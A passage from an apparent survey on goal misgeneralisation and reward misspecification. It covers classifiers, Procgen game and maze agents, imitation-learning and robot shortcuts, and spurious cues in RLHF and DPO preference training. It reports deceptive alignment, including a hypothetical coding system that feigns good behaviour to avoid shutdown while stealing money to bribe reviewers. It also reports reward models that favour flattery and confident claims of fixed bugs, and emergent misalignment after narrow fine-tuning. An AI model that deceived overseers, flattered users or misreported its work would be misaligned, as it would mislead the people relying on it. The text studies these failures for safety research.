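The measure covers classifiers, but two of its properties make "goal" an awkward word for them. First, MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can never be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect, and the wolf classifier affects only its own label, not whether there is snow in the picture. Second, they warn that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if any utility function (a formula that scores each outcome) is allowed. A utility function that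 rewards "wolf" for snowy pictures fits the classifier perfectly, but every other classifier also has a utility function that fits it perfectly. Saying that the wolf classifier has the goal of detecting snow therefore adds little to saying that its output depends on snow.

Ascribing a goal to a policy can predict something new, such as where the agent will go in a maze it has not seen. But a proxy goal and the intended goal predict behaviour about equally well in training, so a high score on the measure there does not tell them apart. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that "true" goals may be those that still predict behaviour after a distribution shift, though they leave this to future work.

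Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. One reason is that it is very hard in general to separate a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Another reason is that having a goal is easy to confuse with being able to reach it. If the mouse is in a grid with a black hole at every turn, the best moves do no better than random ones.

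The granularity point applies to the sphere-visiting agent, which may have learned to follow the bot, to follow anything that moves as the bot does, or to stay near whatever it saw first. The differences between these descriptions matter only where they predict different behaviour, and in those cases a further test can distinguish them. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no finite set of tests settles the description completely, but a developer may only need to know that the agent will follow a guide even when that leads to bad results.

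### When the training signal is wrong

Unlike goal misgeneralisation, reward misspecification comes from a wrong training signal. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy trained on human ratings to grasp a ball with a claw. It instead learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and people rated it highly. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how the policy scores on the training reward. A policy that exploits a misspecified reward scores well on it while doing something unwanted, whereas a policy that misgeneralises scores badly on it in new conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling the problems goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Many writers also call them outer and inner misalignment.

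It can be hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal or was trained on the wrong signal. One example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspected that few of the training questions were harmful, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the ratings as well as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful". That would be goal misgeneralisation. But the raters were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the signal was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings were noisy, with some raters favouring these answers and others not. The answer depends on how the raters would have scored a polite refusal, which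 nobody knows. Cases like this will probably become more common as training data grow too large for anyone to go through.

### Inner optimisers and deception

A learned inner optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a network that has learned to run its own search, guided by an explicit objective. If that objective differs from the training objective, the result can be goal misgeneralisation. Either can occur without the other, as an example from Shah and colleagues shows. An assistant books flights for Alice by scoring each flight and choosing the best. It learns the weights for price, stops and night travel from her past choices. Her real weights are −1 for each unit of price, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night, but the assistant learns +1, −5 and +2.

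| Flight in the training data | Price | Stops | At night | Score, Alice's weights | Score, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Alternative | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Alternative | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights pick the flight that Alice chose, because it was the only non-stop one. If the assistant is offered two non-stop flights, a day flight priced at 3 and a night flight priced at 9, it will book the night flight. It has an explicit objective and searches, but its designers wrote the search, and training set only the three weights. So this is goal misgeneralisation without a learned optimiser. Conversely, Langosco and colleagues mention that an inner optimiser might have the right objective but achieve it by unwanted means, as when a prediction system makes its own forecasts come true.

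Deceptive alignment is a narrower and more worrying possibility. A deceptively aligned model pursues a wrong goal but behaves well in training because it has worked out that bad behaviour would get it shut down or corrected. Shah and colleagues point out that such a model and the intended one would behave identically in training, so even a perfect training signal could not determine which of the two a developer gets. Deception differs from ordinary goal misgeneralisation in the reason for the good behaviour. The sphere-visiting agent followed its bot in training because it had learned to follow the bot, and it openly did the same in the test.

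Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical future programming system that starts with an ordinary proxy goal and later becomes deceptive. The system writes changes to software and learns the goal of getting people to click a "merge" button to accept them. At first, the best way to do that is to write useful software. Later, the system learns from the internet that it is a neural network whose overseers would shut it down for catastrophic behaviour. Its goal has not changed, but it now keeps up the appearance of good behaviour to avoid detection while it secretly steals money to bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

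The distinction affects which remedies work. Training on cases where the intended goal and the spurious one call for different behaviour can correct an agent that follows a bot, but a deceptive model would behave as its developers wished in those cases and keep its goal.

### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a small specialised data set. Researchers found that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may endorse harmful ideologies or behave deceptively on unrelated topics, which they call emergent misalignment. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced it with four data sets, one of which contained only unpopular aesthetic preferences. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on those preferences raised its average score on four tests of misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49.

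Like goal misgeneralisation, this is a surprising extension of what a model learned in training. But in the insecure-code case the examples were bad and the model reproduced them faithfully, so there was no correct training signal. It is also unclear whether the models pursue any coherent goal. Tagade and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most of the models gave many different answers and often failed to identify themselves correctly. In nearly all cases, fine-tuning also reduced the models' ability to recognise their own writing to about chance. Tagade and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning destabilises a model's trained character rather than giving it a coherent bad one.

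If they are right, most of these models fail Shah and colleagues' condition that the behaviour be consistent with some other goal. The evidence is indirect, because a model could be confused about its name and still steadily pursue one aim. GPT-4.1 also kept its usual self-description after the insecure-code training, until the researchers told it to answer as a Python string. They also cite work that found a single "toxic persona" direction in a model's internal activity that strongly controls the misalignment, which fits a coherent character better.

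### Only a failure of skill or coverage?

A critic can describe all these examples without mentioning goals. The sphere-visiting agent met a partner unlike any it had trained with. Gopher extended a pattern from ten dialogues to a case that none of them covered. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which regrew more slowly when fewer were left. As it got better at chopping, it felled nearly all of them, earned almost nothing for a long time, and then learned to leave enough standing. A critic would say the agent had to make this mistake once to learn from it. On this view, the failures come from gaps in the training data or a lack of skill, and more varied training or a more capable model would prevent them.

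The critic is largely right about coverage, and Shah and colleagues agree that goal misgeneralisation is one kind of robustness failure. When they trained the shield-collecting agent on 100-step episodes, long enough to include times without monsters, it behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes. The term is useful because gaps in coverage have different consequences. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate in the tree game to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and no later learning could bring them back, whereas an agent that had lost the ability to chop would have left the trees alone.

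Experiments can test the claim that these failures are shortages of skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measured how well its agents did on a proxy goal as well as on the intended one. One game rewarded only opening chests. In the levels where the two goals called for different behaviour, at most three chests were within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably overvaluing keys. The results suggested that low-scoring policies still had enough skill to collect keys.

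Ngo and colleagues explain why the distinction affects what a developer should do. A policy might plan with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that estimates the reward for each outcome. Better predictions would reduce capability misgeneralisation. But if the reward estimates are biased, better predictions help the policy plan more competently towards the wrong outcome. So a more capable model fixes goal misgeneralisation only if its reward estimates also improve.

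Forming a goal can itself count as a skill, and here the critic has a better point. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies planners that propose targets and then judge them. Judging whether a target is reachable depends on an accurate estimate of the planner's own abilities, so better judgement reduces both kinds of failure. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) lists "goal formation" among the capabilities of language-model agents, and says that it breaks down when a model replaces its instructions with a simpler proxy. Such a model may well misread its instructions less as it becomes more capable. It is less clear that greater capability would help an agent that ignores available evidence, as the sphere-visiting agent ignored its falling reward.

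The examples also don't show how often the failure happens. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of theirs to display it. They would like someone to take features that stay fixed in training, vary them in tests, and count what fraction lead a model to the wrong goal.

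## Game, maze and robot agents that followed a cue

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning, and their design is close to the test that Shah and colleagues would like to see. They adapted games from Procgen, a suite of simple arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. An agent that trains on 100,000 levels can't succeed by memorising moves, so it has to learn general skills such as avoiding enemies and navigating mazes. In each game, the researchers held something fixed during training, such as the position of the reward, and changed it in the test.

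### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. In the test the coin appeared at a random accessible place, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. Going to the coin and going to the end required the same behaviour in every training level, and going to the end was apparently easier to learn.

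A competent agent will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would collect the coin if it were invisible. Even the agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end collected it more often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing in those levels, so they distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that runs to the end of the level. The result also rules out one explanation for the original agent's failure, that networks of this kind can't learn to find a coin.

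The original agent's goal is less clear. Langosco and colleagues point out that heading for a tall, left-facing wall would explain its behaviour just as well as moving right. It may also have had no destination and simply learned to press right and jump when something was in the way. All CoinRun levels run in the same direction, so ordinary test levels can't distinguish between these explanations.

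### The actor and the critic

The agent has two parts, which share the layers that process the image. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates the value of a situation, meaning how much reward will follow from it. During training, the algorithm judges an action roughly by how much better things look afterwards:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here *V* is the critic's estimate, *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after the action, *r* is the reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. A positive δ makes the action more likely. In CoinRun, *r* is zero until the agent touches the coin, so the actor learns most of its moves from rises in the critic's estimate.

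To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues gave it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so the critic had learned a proxy. The researchers then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The critic gave its highest value to the position just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An actor pursuing the same goal would have stopped there or come back after passing through, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right.

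The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin. Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The mismatch could persist because training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent never went past the wall in training and the two proxies never required different actions. After training, the actor acts without the critic, so it could pursue a proxy goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour here.

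The permeable wall rules out the wall as the actor's goal, but the actor may still be running right out of habit. If anything, continuing right past every place where it ever earned a reward looks more like habit than an attempt to reach a particular place.

### Cheese in the corner

The first maze experiment gives better evidence that the agent was heading for a particular place. The agent, a mouse, was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The walls differ from maze to maze, so no fixed pattern of movement would get it there.

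Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, which they enlarged from size 1 to size 16. Performance in fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a small share of random levels had been enough. The difference is probably due to how much reward the agent loses by following the shortcut. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward, while a mouse that goes to the corner and then has to walk ten steps to the cheese loses about 1%, because the researchers discounted rewards by 0.1% per step.

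*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that some channels in such a network track where the cheese is. Replacing their activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere could steer the mouse to a new place. Steering was harder when that place was far from the route to the top right corner. When the substituted activity came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right. A mouse that walks past the cheese may therefore have registered where the cheese is. Describing the corner as its goal summarises which of two influences, the cheese or the corner, is usually stronger.

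### Keys and chests

In the fourth game, a maze contains keys and locked chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although this only delayed its reward. Occasionally it began trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and continued for the rest of the episode while chests stayed shut.

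Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which is less simple than "go to the corner". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also reports that a proxy goal is difficult to define for this game. Alternatively, the agent may have had the intended goal of opening chests but estimated poorly when another key would help. The agent's pursuit of pictures of keys on the screen is evidence against this, since the pictures can't open anything and the agent seems drawn to how a key looks. But it may have mistaken them for real keys.

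The case also shows a gap in the agent-or-device definition, which requires the agent to earn low reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low". An agent that collects useless keys and then opens every chest loses only time, but one that gets stuck on the pictures also leaves chests unopened.

### Yellow gem or red line

The cue in the first maze was position. In the second, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the only cues were visual. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted the agent to reach lines, it pursued the wrong object, but the goal "reach the yellow line" doesn't specify what to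 do in a maze without one.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the obvious explanation that the agent preferred colour to shape. They first found that the game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which made the lines vanish about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They then built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and pure colours, in which both shapes stayed visible. A training run now took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes.

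They began with 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent learned to reach a yellow line and was then tested on the same 1,000 mazes. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps on average, against 96 for random moves, so it was easy to tell whether an agent had kept its skill. Agents stepped on an invisible object on their way to the line about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

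Most agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, although several had no preference. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain why the agents' preferences depended on whether the line was red or green.

The explanation lies in how a computer stores a picture. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid, and training doesn't favour one of them. On a black background, this determines what the agent can later see:

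| Objects in the test maze | Agent that uses only the red grid | Agent that uses only the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Sees both | Sees only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both |
| Red line and green line | Sees only the red line | Sees only the green line |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds to check this. When given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids. Agents' preference for the green line over the red one explained 56% of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line, as expected from the table. The researchers conclude that the choice of grid is arbitrary and that the seed alone can change it. This is the same underspecification as in the earlier cows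 and camels example.

The grids don't fully explain the agents' choices. An agent that uses only the green grid can see both the green line and the yellow gem, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek suppose that these are the agents that went for the line. If so, they chose by shape when colour didn't separate the two objects. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which looks like a preference for lines with a weaker one for green.

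Some seeds produced outliers. Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who examined only a few of these agents would probably have missed it. The researchers caution that their simple mazes may not be varied enough for agents to learn meaningful concepts of colour and shape, so more complex agents might have a real preference between them. In these mazes, though, people described the agent's target as "yellow things", but the agent identified it in some other way.

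### Goals learned in sequence

Each of these agents had a single training objective, whereas developers usually train advanced systems in several stages with different objectives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue in new situations. Their 298 agents learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes. Some had a second stage of training with a different object as the goal, and some trained in mazes that also contained a distractor object, which gave no reward. Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either, in 100 episodes per pair. The 24 test objects, some in colours or shapes that no agent had trained to reach, made 276 pairs.

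No training stage had rewarded agents for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects, so erratic choices would not have been surprising. To check for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess federations rate players, and assumed that the chance of reaching A before B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

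Under the formula, an agent that reaches A before B 73% of the time and B before C 73% of the time must reach A before C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

The consistent scores are good evidence that the agents' choices followed a pattern, but a network would also get consistent scores if it simply responded more strongly to some colours and shapes than to others and moved towards whatever triggered the strongest response. The agents also left most objects alone, and on average they scored these objects below reaching nothing.

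On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But individual agents differed. One trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Early goals also persisted. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although the second stage of training never rewarded either.

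Brown and Young built a simple model that forecasts these preferences from the training history alone. It gives each colour and shape a value and adds them up to get the value of an object. Training on a goal raises the goal's value to a fixed level *v*\* and divides the increase among its features according to how easily the network learns each one. Without the model's allowance for one feature affecting another, the change in the value of feature *i* is

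$$\Delta v_i = \frac{k_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{goal}} k_j}\,\big(v^{*} - v_{\text{goal}}\big)$$

where *k* is the strength of a feature and *v*<sub>goal</sub> is the goal's value before this stage. Brown and Young's fitted strengths are about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. Setting *v*\* to 1 and starting every feature at zero gives these values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
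|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

This simplified version reproduces most of what Brown and Young observed. The red-cross agent goes mainly by shape and the red-diamond agent mainly by colour. Training on red crosses in the second stage does not change the value of diamonds. An agent that already values red learns less about crosses (0.29 instead of 0.66) because red already accounts for part of a red cross's value. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. By the same arithmetic, an agent trained first on red diamonds and then on red crosses would choose a red diamond (0.71 for red + 0.44 for diamond = 1.15) over the red cross it was last rewarded for (1.00). The second stage would not correct this if the mazes contained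 only red crosses.

The full model has 57 parameters, the same for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error as the gap between predicted and observed choice frequencies, where zero is perfect. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a forecast that treats all outcomes as equally likely and 0.092 for scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices. A version that considered only the last stage of training did much worse (0.204), while one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model (0.153). So what an agent trained on matters much more than the order, although the order can change the outcome for particular pairs of goals.

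The finding that shape outweighs colour is consistent with the earlier maze results, because those depended on what the network could easily see. In the original game, a maze could be 25 squares across and the agent's image only 64 pixels, so a square could be less than three pixels wide. Colour is easier to make out than shape at that size. The squares in Brown and Young's mazes were 16 pixels wide, so shapes were easy to make out. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's shapes were also visible, but their agents learned to find a yellow object that they could detect in two ways, and some of the test objects did not appear in the grid that an agent had learned to use. Each of Brown and Young's colours other than black occupies a single grid, so this problem was less likely in their mazes. Brown and Young's result is also an average over many goals, and some of their agents did follow colour. These results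 all fit the rule from the work on classifiers that networks tend to use whichever feature they can extract most easily.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated runs, but the results from the earlier 1,000 agents are a reason for some caution about forecasts for any single agent. Brown and Young's agents also all used the same small network design and training algorithm.

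### The brake light

Researchers in imitation learning described agents that follow a cue several years before the CoinRun experiments. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive by copying recordings of a person driving. The first sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both make few errors on the recordings, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

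Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes from frame 101 to frame 120, and the light follows one frame behind, from 102 to 121. The rule "brake if the light is on" disagrees with the driver only in frames 101 and 121, so it matches the driver in 99.8% of frames. On the road, a network that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking.

As with the red sticker on a damaged parcel, the label causes the cue. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, since it makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. Unlike in the parcel example, the correlation breaks without any change in the outside world, because on the road the network's inputs reflect its own actions instead of the recorded driver's.

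de Haan and colleagues tested the effect by giving agents one extra piece of information, the previous action. In three Atari games they drew it as a small symbol on the screen. They used the same demonstrations and the same network designs with and without it, and trained all the agents until they made almost no errors on held-out demonstrations. Agents that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to play equally well, or never managed it. In Pong they predicted the expert's moves better than the other agents did and still scored worse when they played.

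An earlier driving experiment by other researchers, in scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, showed the same pattern. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the driver's actions better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and collided about twice as often (6.5 collisions against 3.4). The collision counts varied a lot, so the difference in distance is stronger evidence. de Haan and colleagues think the network drove worse because the past positions revealed the driver's previous action. That is plausible, although the experiment's designers did not give this explanation.

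These agents relied on a cue, and the result was mostly incompetence, without much of a wrong goal. "Do whatever you were just doing" describes a car that never brakes fairly well, but so does "has lost the ability to brake", and the agent that plays Pong badly is just incompetent. The cases are relevant to goal misgeneralisation because they show that a policy's own actions can create a cue, and that testing on held-out recordings may then favour the worse policy.

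### Robots that followed the camera

Modern robot policies often learn by imitation too, from large collections of recorded demonstrations. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied policies that receive a camera image and a written instruction. Three of these policies were trained on Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, which has over a million recordings. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated version of a scene from the collection, all three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead. The spoon task comes from one part of the collection, and the can task occurs only in another.

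The collection consists of smaller data sets, which separate teams recorded, each with its own few scenes, camera positions and tasks. Very little overlaps between them, so the look of the scene reveals which data set a recording comes from and, with it, which tasks are likely. For two data sets that share no scenes and no tasks, Xing and colleagues express the strength of the link between scene and task as a number between 0 and 1:

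$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

*C* is the total variety within the two data sets, in bits. If each data set has one camera position and one task, *C* is 0 and the link has its maximum strength of 1, because the camera position determines the task. If each has four equally common camera positions and four equally common tasks, each of these four lists contributes 2 bits, so *C* is 8 and the strength falls to a third. The camera position still identifies the data set. The strength falls because the camera position no longer determines which of that set's four tasks to do, so the policy has to get that from the instruction. The link disappears completely only if the data sets overlap.

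One experiment tested this on a real robot arm. The researchers took π0, a policy already trained on large robot data sets, and trained it further on two sets of demonstrations. The first set showed the arm carrying out one instruction, filmed from position A, and the second showed it carrying out a different instruction, filmed from position B. When the researchers gave the second instruction with the camera at A, the arm tended to carry out the first. It succeeded in only 20% of these swapped tests, and people who watched it scored how much it followed the camera position at 0.6 out of 1. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75% and cut the score to 0.

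This comes closer to goal misgeneralisation than the brake light does, because the arm competently did something nobody had asked for. Training on a third object was enough to make it do the right task, although the new demonstrations showed neither of the original instructions in its swapped position. That roughly meets Shah and colleagues' condition that a little tuning should reveal the capability. The behaviour also fits a less goal-like description, in which the camera position triggers a stored movement and the arm pursues no object. The team's simulated experiments used pairs of data sets that linked each range of camera positions to its own object positions. A policy that relies on the camera position there goes to where the object was in training and ignores where it is now, which is closer to replaying a movement than to seeking an object.

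More variety in the training data did not always help. In one simulated test, researchers increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. The policy's success on new combinations of task and camera position dropped to zero, because every position now identified a single task. A policy relies less on the camera position when it sees the same task from several positions and several tasks from the same position.

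Xing and colleagues controlled the cue in these experiments, but they did not identify which cue led the three original policies to the can of Coke. Candidates include camera position and background texture, which Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, name as a typical shortcut for robots trained in only a few rooms.

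## Language models trained on preferences and rewards

Developers usually finish training a language model with feedback on whole answers. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers and mark the better one. In training on task rewards, a program or a second model scores the result, such as the solution to a maths problem. Neither kind of feedback shows which property of the answer made it better or earned the score, so the model can learn to produce features that only correlate with good answers.

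### Learning from pairs

Each example in preference training consists of a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these examples to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's scores *r* stand for a chance of winning:

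$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It compares the language model π with a frozen copy from before this stage of training, π<sub>ref</sub>, and calculates a margin for each pair:

$$m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(\text{winner})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{winner})} - \ln\frac{\pi(\text{loser})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{loser})}\right]$$

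The margin *m* measures how much more training has raised the winner's probability than the loser's, scaled by β. The loss is −ln σ(*m*). At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the winner's probability relative to the loser's, the loss falls to 0.41.

A reward model can lower its training loss by relying on any property that preferred responses have more often than rejected ones. Thorough answers tend to be long, so length can serve as a cue for thoroughness. Users are often right, so agreement with them can serve as a cue for accuracy, but this agreement becomes flattery when a user is wrong. A confident report that a bug is fixed usually accompanies a working repair, so the report can serve as a cue for success, at least when the rater does not run the program. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based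 Reward Learning* (2025) describes reward models that exploit length, an agreeable tone and flattery in this way.

As with InstructGPT's advice on stealing, a model that pads its answers may have misgeneralised from correct ratings, or it may have learned a preference for long answers that the raters actually have. Real data probably contain both causes. A developer could separate them for a given cue, such as compliments to the user, by showing raters the same answer with and without the cue and checking whether their choices change.

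### Two routes by which a cue gains weight

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, ICML, 2026) analyses how much weight preference training gives a cue when changing only the cue would not change raters' choices. The analysis makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the model values an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, some intended and some cues, and training can change only the weights. The second is that the margins stay small throughout training, so the loss function is close to quadratic.

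At the start of training, every margin is 0 and every pair pushes the weights equally hard, in proportion to the difference between winner and loser. If winners are on average longer than losers, the very first step therefore gives length a positive weight. Later steps could in principle undo this, so Moya and colleagues solve for the weights at which training comes to rest. With one intended feature and one cue, both scaled so that the average squared difference within a pair is 1, their solution reduces to

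$$w_c = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{a_c - k\,a_s}{1-k^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{a_s - k\,a_c}{1-k^2}$$

Here *w*<sub>c</sub> and *w*<sub>s</sub> are the weights that training adds to the intended feature and the cue, and *a*<sub>c</sub> and *a*<sub>s</sub> are the average amounts by which winners exceed losers on each. The link *k* is the average product of the two differences, which is positive if the better answer in a pair also tends to be longer.

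The cue can gain weight in two ways. The average difference *a*<sub>s</sub> can add weight even if length has no link with quality. The link *k* can also pass weight from the intended feature to the cue, even if winners and losers are equally long on average, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. The table gives some values for β = 1 and *a*<sub>c</sub> = 0.1.

| Average difference in cue | Link | Weight on intended feature | Weight on cue |
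|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Leakage alone makes the weight on length negative in this example. Better answers tend to be longer, but winning answers are on average no longer than losing ones. At equal quality, the shorter answer must therefore have won more often, so the model learns to penalise length.

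In the third row, the two routes cancel. Moya and colleagues allow for this by saying that the cue's weight is "generically" nonzero. An important exception arises when raters go only by the intended feature, their chance of choosing the better answer follows the formula for reward models above, and the model can read the feature exactly. Winners are then longer only by as much as their quality predicts, so *a*<sub>s</sub> equals *k* times *a*<sub>c</sub>. The cue gets no weight because it adds no information about the label, which fits the rule from the earlier discussion of average-error training.

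So the theorem is less sweeping than it appears, and something else has to keep the routes from cancelling. The raters may respond to length after all, as in the fourth row. The model may detect quality less reliably than it detects length. The value of an answer may not be a weighted sum of the features. Or the cue and an intended feature may always differ together, so the data cannot separate them. All of these seem common in practice. Moya and colleagues say their theory depends only on the statistics of the differences, not on a particular account of how raters choose.

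### Why more comparisons do not help

A model trained on a finite number of pairs can do badly in use for two reasons, which Moya and colleagues separate. Let *L* be the loss under the conditions of use, *w* the weights that the developer ends up with, *w*<sub>train</sub> the weights that unlimited training data would give, and *w*<sub>use</sub> the best weights for the conditions of use. Then

$$L(w) - L(w_{\text{use}}) = \underbrace{L(w_{\text{train}}) - L(w_{\text{use}})}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{L(w) - L(w_{\text{train}})}_{\text{estimation}}$$

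More pairs from the same source bring *w* closer to *w*<sub>train</sub>, so the estimation part shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, while the shift part does not change.

The cue's weight does harm only if the cue's statistics change. To a first approximation, the loss rises by β/2 times the cue's weight times the fall in the average difference *a*<sub>s</sub>. If winners are still longer by the same margin in use, the loss does not rise. If length no longer correlates with winning, the cue doesn't mislead the model on average, but it adds noise to every comparison. If the correlation reverses, the cue pushes the model toward the wrong answer as strongly as it used to push it toward the right one. The analysis also applies to RLHF reward models, since their loss is a special case of DPO's. A small weight can matter more there than the loss suggests,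 because a slight change in scores can change which answer is picked when a system always picks the highest-scoring one.

Moya and colleagues checked the theory on linear models. The trained weights matched the formula when the margins were small. With larger margins, the formula underestimated the cue's weight until the researchers corrected it for the flattening of the loss curve.

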